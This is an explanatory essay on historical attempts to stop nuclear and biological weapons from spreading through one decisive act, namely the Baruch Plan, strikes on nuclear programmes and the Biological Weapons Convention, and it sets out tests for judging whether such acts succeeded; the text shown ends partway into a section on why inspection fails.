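# Attempts to stop the spread of a dangerous technology by one decisive act: the Baruch Plan, strikes on nuclear programmes and the Biological Weapons Convention

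## What were these attempts meant to stop, and what would count as success?

Several times since the 1940s, governments have tried to stop a dangerous technology from spreading with one large step. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have run the dangerous parts of nuclear energy. From Norway in 1942 to Iran in 2025 and 2026, states attacked nuclear plants they feared would give an enemy the bomb. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons outright.

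All of these efforts aimed to stop proliferation, the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to states or groups that lacked it. Most policy against proliferation is slow and never finished. It relies on export controls, inspections, sanctions and agreements that need renewing every few years. A decisive act is a single treaty, transfer of control or attack meant to settle the problem more quickly, either for good or for a long time.

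Such an act can take three forms, each with different requirements. A transfer of control moves the technology from national hands to a common body, so it needs the consent of every state that matters, including the one that is ahead. Destruction needs no consent, but it does need a chokepoint, meaning a facility, material or supplier without which a programme cannot continue. The Allies repeatedly attacked one plant in occupied Norway because, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, they believed it was the main chokepoint of the German programme. Prohibition leaves the technology where it is and forbids one use of it, so it depends on the parties making promises and having some reason to believe each other.

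These attempts are difficult because the technologies are dual-use, meaning that their materials, equipment or knowledge serve both civilian and weapons purposes. A government that wants to suppress the weapons rarely wants to give up nuclear power or vaccines. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, points out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. It therefore compares technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. If the two uses look alike, other states need close inspection to feel safe, but if the technology is used everywhere, close inspection also reveals many unrelated secrets. Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart in both nuclear technology and biotechnology, but the two fields differ greatly in how widely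 they are used.

### Two routes to a nuclear bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States used both in 1945, uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb (Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, text adapted from their book *Unmaking the Bomb*, 2014).

The uranium route requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above the roughly 0.7 per cent found in natural uranium. Most power reactors need a few per cent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, classes uranium above 20 per cent as highly enriched and says weapon-grade usually means more than 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in the fuel of an operating reactor, and a state that wants it must then separate it from the rest of the spent fuel. *Fissile Materials Basics*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that spent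 fuel is so radioactive that this work requires heavily shielded buildings and remote handling.

Both materials are man-made, and producing them takes significant industrial facilities and scientific expertise, the National Academies observe in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). Most of the effort of the wartime American bomb project went into making the material rather than the bomb itself. When President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima, he spoke of "two great plants and many lesser works". A nuclear programme therefore depends on a few large, expensive sites that an international body could own, inspectors could visit, or an air force could bomb.

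Knowing where a nuclear plant is does not show whether it is meant for weapons, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The work looks much the same until quite late. Vaynman and Volpe collected declassified American documents in which officials worried about this. In 1957 the CIA judged that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need "only relatively little investment" to begin a weapons programme. A senior official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear facility but usually could not tell what went on inside it without inspection. The State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would also be closest to a bomb.

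### Why biology is different

Biological weapons do not require large plants, as nuclear weapons do. The organisms are microscopic, and people can work on them in small laboratories with equipment that hospitals, universities and food companies routinely buy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building that may also hold commercial processes of no military interest.

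An international authority could conceivably have run the world's enrichment plants in 1946, when there were hardly any, but a body that tried to own everything capable of growing a dangerous microbe would have to take over businesses such as breweries. Bombing is not much more promising against biological weapons, since a state that loses one laboratory can move to another. That leaves prohibition, but compliance is hard to check. An inspector who wanted to be sure that a drug company made only drugs would have to see much of what the company most wants to hide from its competitors.

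Vaynman and Volpe date the change to about 1953. Before the revolution in molecular biology, biotechnology was a narrow field in which they think modest agreements were possible. Afterwards it spread through the civilian economy and entered what they call a "dead zone", where states cannot check on each other without revealing too much and arms control should fail. Yet governments did sign a ban on biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this as moderate support for their theory because the treaty had no verification. That is a little generous, since the theory implied there would be no treaty, though it does better at explaining what kind of treaty emerged.

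According to the same account, the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is fairly separate from the rest of a country's military. Inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. When West German officials considered international inspection in 1967, they feared Soviet industrial espionage in the nuclear field but raised no worry about wider military secrets. They even saw an advantage in inspection, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

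### Inspection, and attack

Verification means the inspections, declarations and monitoring that parties use to check that others keep an agreement. Inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose the inspected state to attack, for instance by showing an enemy where to aim. This inherent problem is called the transparency-security trade-off.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, does most of this work in the nuclear field. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that its use stays peaceful. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

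The agency's checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state, plans its checks, carries them out and draws a formal conclusion. The stated aim of safeguards is to deter misuse through early detection, since they cannot physically stop a government from misusing its own uranium. In 1977 an advisory group proposed figures for how much missing material should count and how soon inspectors should notice, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC). Inspectors also depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the declared material is. If they lose access, the record breaks and is hard to reconstruct later.

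States accept safeguards chiefly because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article III obliges each of these countries to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021). These countries may still enrich uranium and run reactors. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are also members, but they keep their weapons and open selected facilities to inspectors voluntarily. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined and accept safeguards only on particular items. The NPT is not a decisive act in the sense used here, because it left the dangerous plants in national hands and relies on checking them year after year. The Biological Weapons Convention does not even have a formal inspection process,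 as Wasil and colleagues note.

Some governments have preferred counterproliferation strikes, which are attacks on another state's facilities meant to delay or end its weapons programme. Much of the argument about these strikes is about timing. A preemptive attack responds to a danger the attacker thinks is imminent, while a preventive attack responds to one it expects later, on the reasoning that the enemy will never again be so weak. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability in the Middle East* (2025), calls Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran preventive on those grounds.

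The distinction matters legally because a state facing an imminent attack has a much stronger claim to self-defence. Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor have therefore called it preemptive, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer notes in a policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann's study of attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, points out that the strikes that caused delay came well before any threat was imminent, which is also when an attacker's case under international law is weakest.

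### Five tests of success

A strike can destroy a nuclear plant without delaying the bomb, so the damage is a poor measure of success. In an invented country, Veldia, the only enrichment plant needs two years to produce enough fissile material for a bomb, and engineers need four years to finish a working design, so the bomb is four years away. An enemy air force now destroys the plant, but the engineers and their drawings survive and design work continues. Veldia rebuilds the plant in eighteen months and produces the material in another two years. The material is ready six months before the design, so the strike has not delayed the bomb.

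Small changes to the story give very different results, even if the raid does the same damage. Perhaps a vital part of the plant came from abroad, no supplier will sell another, and Veldia needs ten years to replace it. Then the bomb arrives after twelve years, eight years later than without the raid. Or perhaps the government was half-hearted about the project until the raid frightened it into enlarging the design team, which now finishes in three years. Then Veldia has its bomb after three and a half years, six months sooner than without the raid.

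The first test of a decisive act is how long it delayed a usable weapon, not how many buildings it destroyed. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, give several reasons why destroying buildings may not delay a weapon for long: a programme may have many sites, the attacker may not know about all of them, and a country with enough skilled people can rebuild quickly. The European Leadership Network's *Significant achievements, yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved* similarly argues that force can disrupt a programme but cannot erase what a determined state already knows. For a ban or a transfer of control, the delay is the number of years that states go without a weapon they would otherwise have built.

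A second test is whether the state's motive for having the weapon grew stronger or weaker. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that this depends on how advanced the programme was when it was attacked. A country at an early stage may decide that starting again is not worth it. One that has already invested heavily has officials with a stake in continuing, and the attack gives them a new argument, that only a nuclear weapon would have deterred it. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and the three clear cases of targeted attack can hardly support a stronger claim. A treaty can also weaken or strengthen the motive. It may remove the fear of a rival's weapon, or it may persuade a cynical government that its rivals have disarmed and that a secret arsenal would now be worth more.

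A third question is whether outsiders can see more or less of the programme afterwards. Bombing can destroy the visible part of a programme and drive the rest underground, and Braut-Hegghammer warns that the outside world may then feel safer than it is. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that damage above ground is fairly easy to assess but that judgements about underground plants are bound to be speculative. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet that campaigns for military restraint, warned against mistaking "visible damage for verifiable constraint". Other governments may learn more from a plant under inspection than from a ruined one, even if the working plant is more dangerous.

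The fourth test is how much harm the attempt itself may do. Fuhrmann separates the military consequences of a strike, such as retaliation or a larger war, from what he calls normative costs, the condemnation and isolation a state may face for breaking the rule against preventive force. Treaties cause deaths far less directly, but inspectors may carry off secrets, useful civilian work may suffer, and a state that keeps its promise runs the risk that another will not.

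Finally, judging success requires an estimate of what would probably have happened without the act. Reiter makes one for the 1981 raid in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). He works out how much plutonium the reactor could have made, considers whether inspectors would have caught Iraq diverting it, and traces what the Iraqi programme did after the attack. If inspectors in Veldia would have raised the alarm in time, or if its next government would have dropped the project, then Veldia would not have built a bomb even without the raid.

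This test is the least certain of the five, and the others depend on it. Measuring a delay requires knowing when a state got the weapon and when it would have got it otherwise, and the historical record contains at most the first date. Bans are hard to judge for the same reason. A treaty deserves credit for a state's restraint only if that state would otherwise have built the weapon, and governments seldom leave much of a record about weapons they never wanted.

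## What did the Baruch Plan propose?

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, when the United States was still the only country with the atomic bomb. It proposed an international body called the Atomic Development Authority. The name and most of the plan came from a report that five consultants had finished three months earlier.

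### From Bohr to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the idea of international control with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August, a year before Hiroshima. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling the technology. In a memorandum for Roosevelt dated July 1944, he warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that he did not explain who would check on whom, or what would happen to existing weapons and plants.

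Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, proposed a series of steps in November 1945. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. Inspections would follow, while governments gradually exchanged what they knew about raw materials and plants, leaving the most secret know-how until last. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps.

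In the same month, the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on the subject. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, notes that the Soviet Union had secured a clause making the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto the Council's decisions.

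The American government still needed a position. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. One was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks of study, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They offered it as "a place to begin" and left many details open. Bush sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter recommending the report, although its central argument was that inspections of the kind he had proposed in November would not be enough on their own.

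### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, first tried to design an inspection system. They assumed that governments would promise not to build bombs but would keep running their own reactors and enrichment plants. Because the work is nearly the same for peaceful and military purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each government intended to do with the product. They concluded unanimously that such a system offered "no prospect of security".

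Part of their objection was technical. Material could be diverted at any stage between the mine and the weapon, and no single checkpoint was reliable enough to replace the others. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. The field was changing so quickly that an agency that only inspected others would soon fall behind, and it would struggle to find types of factory it didn't know about.

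The consultants thought the human difficulties were even worse. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, one kind of enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would be foreigners who questioned people of every rank and kept track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. Able scientists would not want such a job, and the consultants feared it would attract the sort of men who had once joined Prohibition squads.

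Every inspection would also imply that the host government might be cheating. Inspections would lead to quarrels about obstruction, threats and bribes. The suspicion could itself cause cheating, because a government that believed its rival had a secret programme would have a strong reason to start its own. The consultants therefore concluded that the underlying problem was national rivalry over dangerous plants, which better inspectors could not solve.

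The consultants were making a forecast, since nobody had yet tried to inspect a nuclear industry. The IAEA has since inspected nationally owned plants for decades, which shows that much of what they thought unworkable can be organised and run. It is harder to say whether it provides the security they had in mind. They called inspection a vital part of any system, but wanted to reduce it to a manageable size.

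### Ownership of the mines and plants

The consultants' solution began with uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, the other useful element, can produce bomb material only with uranium to start the process. The consultants expected prospectors to find new uranium deposits, but they understood from geologists that rich ores occur only in special conditions, so an international body would have a limited area to watch.

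Control of uranium mines turned out to be a weaker basis for the plan than its drafters had hoped. By the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than people had believed, and Summerscales (2026) judges in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

Barnard and colleagues proposed that the Atomic Development Authority own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and mine and refine the ore itself. It would also own and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity. No country could legally do any of this on its own.

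Ownership would make cheating much easier to detect because, as the consultants put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Suppose Veldia, the invented country of the previous section, opens a uranium mine. If Veldia has only promised not to build bombs, the mine is legal, and an inspector has to show that some of the ore is going to a weapons programme. If only the Authority may mine uranium, the inspector has to show only that the mine exists.

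Running the industry would also give the Authority knowledge that an agency limited to inspection would lack. It could offer scientists interesting work and use the same people to check on others. Its engineers could design plants so that missing material was easy to notice, and could leave a deposit unmined if its output was too hard to audit. They would visit national laboratories partly as advisers, which the consultants expected to be less offensive and more revealing than a formal inspection.

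Some intrusion would remain. The Authority's geologists would need access to many countries, and the right to return to any region as knowledge improved. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to allow access. The consultants hoped that little other formal inspection would be necessary, because a secret programme large enough to matter "should be impossible to hide". Their proposal depended heavily on this view, although earlier in the report they had allowed that even a vast effort might be concealed.

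### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants wanted the Authority to run only dangerous activities, which they defined as those that helped to solve one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing the fissile material, or turning that material into a weapon. The Authority would therefore have a monopoly on uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. It would do the weapons research itself so that no government could surprise it with a new method.

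Governments and companies could do the rest under licence. The most clearly safe activity was the use of radioactive tracers, small amounts of material that doctors and scientists follow through a body or a chemical process. Small research reactors were also safe because they could not make a significant amount of plutonium. The consultants considered large power reactors close to the borderline and would license them only if they burned "denatured" fuel leased from the Authority.

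Denaturing meant adding something to uranium-235 or plutonium that would spoil it for bombs but leave it usable as fuel. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could remove the additive, though only with complex plants and considerable skill. They thought a government that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

Doubts about denaturing arose almost at once. The State Department (1946) announced on 9 April, less than two weeks after publishing the report, that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had called together leading scientists to consider how much safety it gave. By June, Baruch was telling the United Nations commission that the public seemed to have overestimated it. Zaidi and Dafoe now say that denaturing is not technically possible. That slightly overstates the case for uranium, since ordinary power-reactor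 fuel is too dilute for a bomb. But a country with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution, and plutonium offers no comparable protection. The mistake mattered because the consultants' margin of two or three years depended partly on the time needed to remove the additive.

Even on the consultants' own assumptions, the Authority would have been an enormous enterprise. The safe reactors could run only on material from dangerous ones, which would generate about as much power. If nuclear power became common, the Authority would therefore produce roughly half of it and have to sell electricity inside national economies. The consultants also expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to move as science advanced, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. They left open how the Authority would take back an activity that governments had already begun if it was later judged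 dangerous.

### What would happen if a country seized a plant?

The army of any country that hosted an international plant could seize it. Barnard and colleagues did not expect the Authority to prevent this by force, and thought that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, probably under a scheme written into the charter. If a country seized the plutonium plant on its soil, everyone would know that it had warlike intentions, and its rivals could take over the plants on theirs, so it would gain no advantage by moving first.

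The plan was meant to stop proliferation, but it had a serious drawback because it would put the means of making a bomb in countries that did not have them. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. Once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. If the system collapsed, several states could therefore be closer to a bomb than they would have been without it.

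The consultants accepted this because they did not believe the American monopoly could last. They noted general agreement that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. They saw a choice between the spread of plants that everyone could observe and the spread of secret national programmes. That argument is reasonable if the monopoly was about to end, but weaker if it had nearly twenty years left.

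They said less about how to get from an American monopoly to an international one. The Authority would take charge of raw materials first, then production plants, and finally work on explosives. The United States would disclose information in the same order, ending with the details of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year programme. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but neither the committee nor the consultants set a date. Until the change was complete, the United States would still have large plants on its own territory, so it would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

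### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the distribution of nuclear plants among nations. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several likely motives for his changes, including protecting the United States if the plan failed, concern for private business, and reluctance to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report.

Baruch's best-known change was to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with penalties fixed in the treaty. The consultants had designed a system of warnings and left governments to decide how to respond. In *The Baruch Plan* he listed the offences: possessing or using an atomic bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He also suggested that individuals could be held responsible, as at the Nuremberg trials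 of German leaders.

Baruch did not specify the penalties in his speech and left the nations to decide how severe they should be, though Zaidi and Dafoe say they included the possibility of atomic attack.

The Security Council veto would have let any of the five countries that held it block its own punishment. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He limited the exception to atomic energy. He argued that the Council could not spend months debating a violation if a government could use a seized plant to make a bomb within a year.

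Baruch's other changes are harder to establish. Zaidi and Dafoe say he insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets before the United States gave up much. They describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the process. Baruch did want information on world supplies of uranium and thorium to be one of the Authority's earliest aims. But the consultants had already made raw materials its first job, so their plan had the same imbalance.

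According to the same account, Baruch shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry, but his speech is vaguer. He wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements, and said the form of control over each type of deposit would depend on local facts. That left room for private mines under licence, whereas the consultants had wanted the Authority to do the mining. Yet he also wanted supplies brought under the Authority's "dominion" and called tight control of raw materials a keystone of the plan. The negotiators would have had to settle what this meant.

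What would happen to the American bombs had been an open question. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making them and dispose of those it had, but only once a system of control was working and the punishments were in place. He gave no date for this either.

### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that started with disarmament, the last step in Baruch's. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) was only three pages long. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, countries that signed would give up making and using atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. Any country could join, including those outside the United Nations.

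Zaidi and Dafoe add that Gromyko proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to see that countries kept the agreement. The veto would still apply. Countries would keep control of their own mines and plants, so the proposal was close to the simple ban that both the consultants and Baruch had rejected as too dependent on good faith.

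| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium deposits and runs all dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous activities; control of mines varies by deposit | No transfer of mines or plants |
| Inspection | Mostly of raw materials, with light supervision of licensed reactors | Much the same, with guaranteed access for the Authority's staff | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
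| Sequence | Raw materials, then plants, then explosives | Control in stages, with disarmament after control works | Ban and disarmament first |
| Penalties | None specified; a violation serves as a warning to other states | Fixed in the treaty, with no veto | National laws within six months; veto kept in the Security Council |
| When American bombs go | No date | No date; after control and penalties are in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

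Gromyko later rejected the common view that he wanted only national governments to punish violators. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting of the commission's control committee on 31 July that the Security Council could also take international action and, if necessary, impose sanctions. He said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. The American consultants shared some of his doubts about inspection, but they had concluded that governments should therefore hand over their dangerous plants. Under Gromyko's plan governments would keep the plants, and the veto would remain, so the Soviet Union and the United States could each block sanctions against itself.

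## Why did the Baruch Plan fail, and could it have succeeded?

The twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission argued over the American and Soviet plans for six months. On 30 December 1946 it approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, but Poland and the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

### The negotiations of 1946

Baruch's speech in June was well received in public, but Time's *International* reported that delegates were already criticising the veto clause in private as "unrealistic". In July the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, wrote to Truman on 23 July that the talks were heading for deadlock. In the letter, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he complained that the tests,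 the continued production of bombs and the search for distant air bases made American talk of peace look like lip service. The letter became public in September, and Truman asked him to resign.

Positions hardened in the last week of October. Baruch said in New York that the United States would sign nothing that included a veto. The Ashburton Guardian's *United States' Stand* (1946) quoted him as saying of disarming alone, "That way is suicide." The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the plan was meant to keep the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might get atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

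The Soviet position moved a little in private. The historian David Holloway describes Stalin's cables from these months in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its case was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov then proposed adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it on 9 November. The inspectors would come under the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* claims that neither side "budged an inch" after Baruch's speech. That is slightly too strong, but neither side gave way on what the other cared about most.

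Baruch wanted a vote before the end of the year, but a majority of the Commission opposed his demand for an immediate one. Time's *Atomic Age* criticised him for treating any suggested change to the plan as an outrage. He eventually accepted a Canadian compromise, under which the Commission would approve the plan in principle and a working committee would adjust the wording. The Commission held that vote on 20 December. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946), ten members voted in favour, Poland abstained and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion.

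Ten days later Gromyko raised three objections to the final report. The report did not place the control system within the Security Council, its treatment of the veto amounted to revising the United Nations Charter, and it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. He asked the Commission to go through Baruch's December proposals item by item. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that this would throw away six months of work. The Australians suggested that the two opponents might abstain and list the passages they disliked, and both abstained.

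Later accounts often get this vote wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, while Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, correctly places it in the Commission but dates it to 31 December. The Australian cable sent that evening and the New York Herald Tribune's report of the next morning, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, confirm the correct body and date. The body matters because the abstentions did not stop the Commission from adopting its report, but the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

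### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

The UN's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) went into some technical detail, including a chapter on how to detect and prevent the diversion of uranium from declared enrichment plants. The Security Council asked for a second report in March 1947.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union submitted a control plan that provided for inspection but left the plants in national hands. A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records one speaker's complaint that the Americans had called inspection the most effective method until the Soviets offered it, and then found it less important. The complaint is a little unfair, because the American consultants had argued from the start that inspecting nationally owned plants would not be enough.

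The Commission admitted an impasse in its third report, in 1948. In June that year the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the majority's work. In November the General Assembly approved the majority plan by forty votes to six, but the vote had no practical effect. Diplomats had also discussed giving each country a quota of atomic production. In instructions from that November, included in the Wilson Center documents, the Soviet Union called quotas useless without a ban on the weapons.

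The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. In October the six governments that the Assembly had asked to look for common ground reported that they still disagreed on fundamentals. Zaidi and Dafoe note that neither side's bomb programme had slowed during the talks. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 by 1949.

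### Did the order of the stages sink the plan?

In the best-known objection to Baruch's timetable, Wallace argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The plan asked Moscow to give up both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue. Wallace instead wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", so that each side would know what it would get and when.

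Gromyko was right about the imbalance, but reversing the order only moved the risk to the other side, because his plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone had surveyed Soviet territory. A better treaty might have had both sides make smaller concessions at the same time, for example by stopping American bomb production when the survey of Soviet ores began. American officials had already considered a more flexible sequence in a State Department plan of December 1945, which Zaidi and Dafoe name after the officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky. It allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

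The timetable gave Moscow a good reason to reject Baruch's offer, but Moscow might have rejected a fairer one too. Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a September 1946 press report, says Wallace himself conceded that the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up.

### Was the veto important?

Baruch treated the veto as the central issue, but Wallace thought it was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty and began making bombs, other governments would have to decide whether to fight, and a vote in the Security Council would not settle that. *Atomic Power*, a January 1947 newspaper column in Papers Past, quotes an unnamed source close to the talks as saying that the discovery of a secret bomb plant in a big country "means war". He was trying to explain why the veto mattered, but his example suggests that it did not.

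The columnist Walter Lippmann wrote in the New York Herald Tribune in early 1947 that Moscow wanted the United States to destroy its existing bombs and agree to a ban, and that this mattered more to it than the veto or inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that removing the veto would probably have had no strategic value, since only the threat of war could have enforced the treaty.

These arguments are convincing about punishment, but they omit the veto's other use. The Commission's report also said that the great powers should have no veto over the Authority's ordinary work. The Authority would have decided where to build reactors, which mines to open and how much fuel each country received. On the evidence of December 1946, the Soviet Union could expect to lose such votes by about ten to two. A government could reasonably fear that kind of control over its industry even if it never meant to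 build a bomb.

The dispute over the veto was a real obstacle, but it could not have decided the matter alone. Even if Baruch had dropped his demand that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, Gromyko would still have insisted on banning atomic weapons before setting up international controls.

### Stalin's own bomb

The strongest evidence that no offer would have worked is Soviet. Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either.

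In the Wilson Center essay, Holloway reads the cables more cautiously than Gromyko does. Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely and approved changes line by line, but that does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its atomic monopoly, and an alternative that sounded reasonable served that purpose whether or not anyone accepted it.

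Gromyko's statement is a recollection by a man who had defended the Soviet position in public, so it should be read with some caution, but it is consistent with what the Soviet government did at the time. Stalin kept spending on the bomb throughout the negotiations, even though the country was rebuilding from the war. Williams adds that Stalin was "close to achieving" a bomb, but in 1946 the first Soviet test was still nearly three years away. At that stage, an agreement that froze everyone's programme would have put the Soviet Union at its greatest disadvantage, because the United States would have kept what it had learned.

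### American confidence in the monopoly

The United States also had less reason to compromise if it expected to be the only country with the bomb for many years. According to Williams, General Groves thought the Soviet Union would need another one or two decades to build one, and Byrnes saw the bomb as a trump card in his meetings with the Soviets. Baruch came to believe the United States could insist on its own terms because "we've got it and they haven't".

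Other officials had much better estimates. In September 1944, Bush and James Conant, another senior science official, advised that another country could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came almost exactly four years after Hiroshima. If Truman and Baruch had believed the shorter estimate, waiting would have looked more dangerous, although they could also have seen a short monopoly as a reason to build bombs faster.

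Besides confidence, the United States had a military motive for keeping the bomb. Its army was demobilising rapidly while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe, so the bomb seemed to make up for a weakness in conventional forces. The Los Alamos National Laboratory says Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Only a working control system could have provided those guarantees, and the Soviet Union would not accept one while the American weapons existed.

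### Espionage, Iran and Europe

The talks also came at a bad time, because American distrust of the Soviet Union was already high before Baruch presented his plan. Zaidi and Dafoe list four events from February and March 1946: the exposure of a Soviet spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" advocating containing the Soviet Union, Moscow's failure to meet a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech.

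Espionage also weakened the American offer. Baruch proposed to release atomic information in stages, as a reward for cooperation, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents. The United States was therefore asking for large concessions in return for information that the Soviet Union partly had.

The wider quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union cannot fully explain the failure, since the two countries agreed to limit weapons in 1972 and again in 1987, when they still distrusted each other. A fuller explanation must also include why atomic control was so hard for these two countries in particular.

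### A model of why inspection fails

Rival states would save money by agreeing to stop arming, and each could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors verify its compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because of a transparency-security trade-off: letting inspectors in would often endanger a state's security too much.

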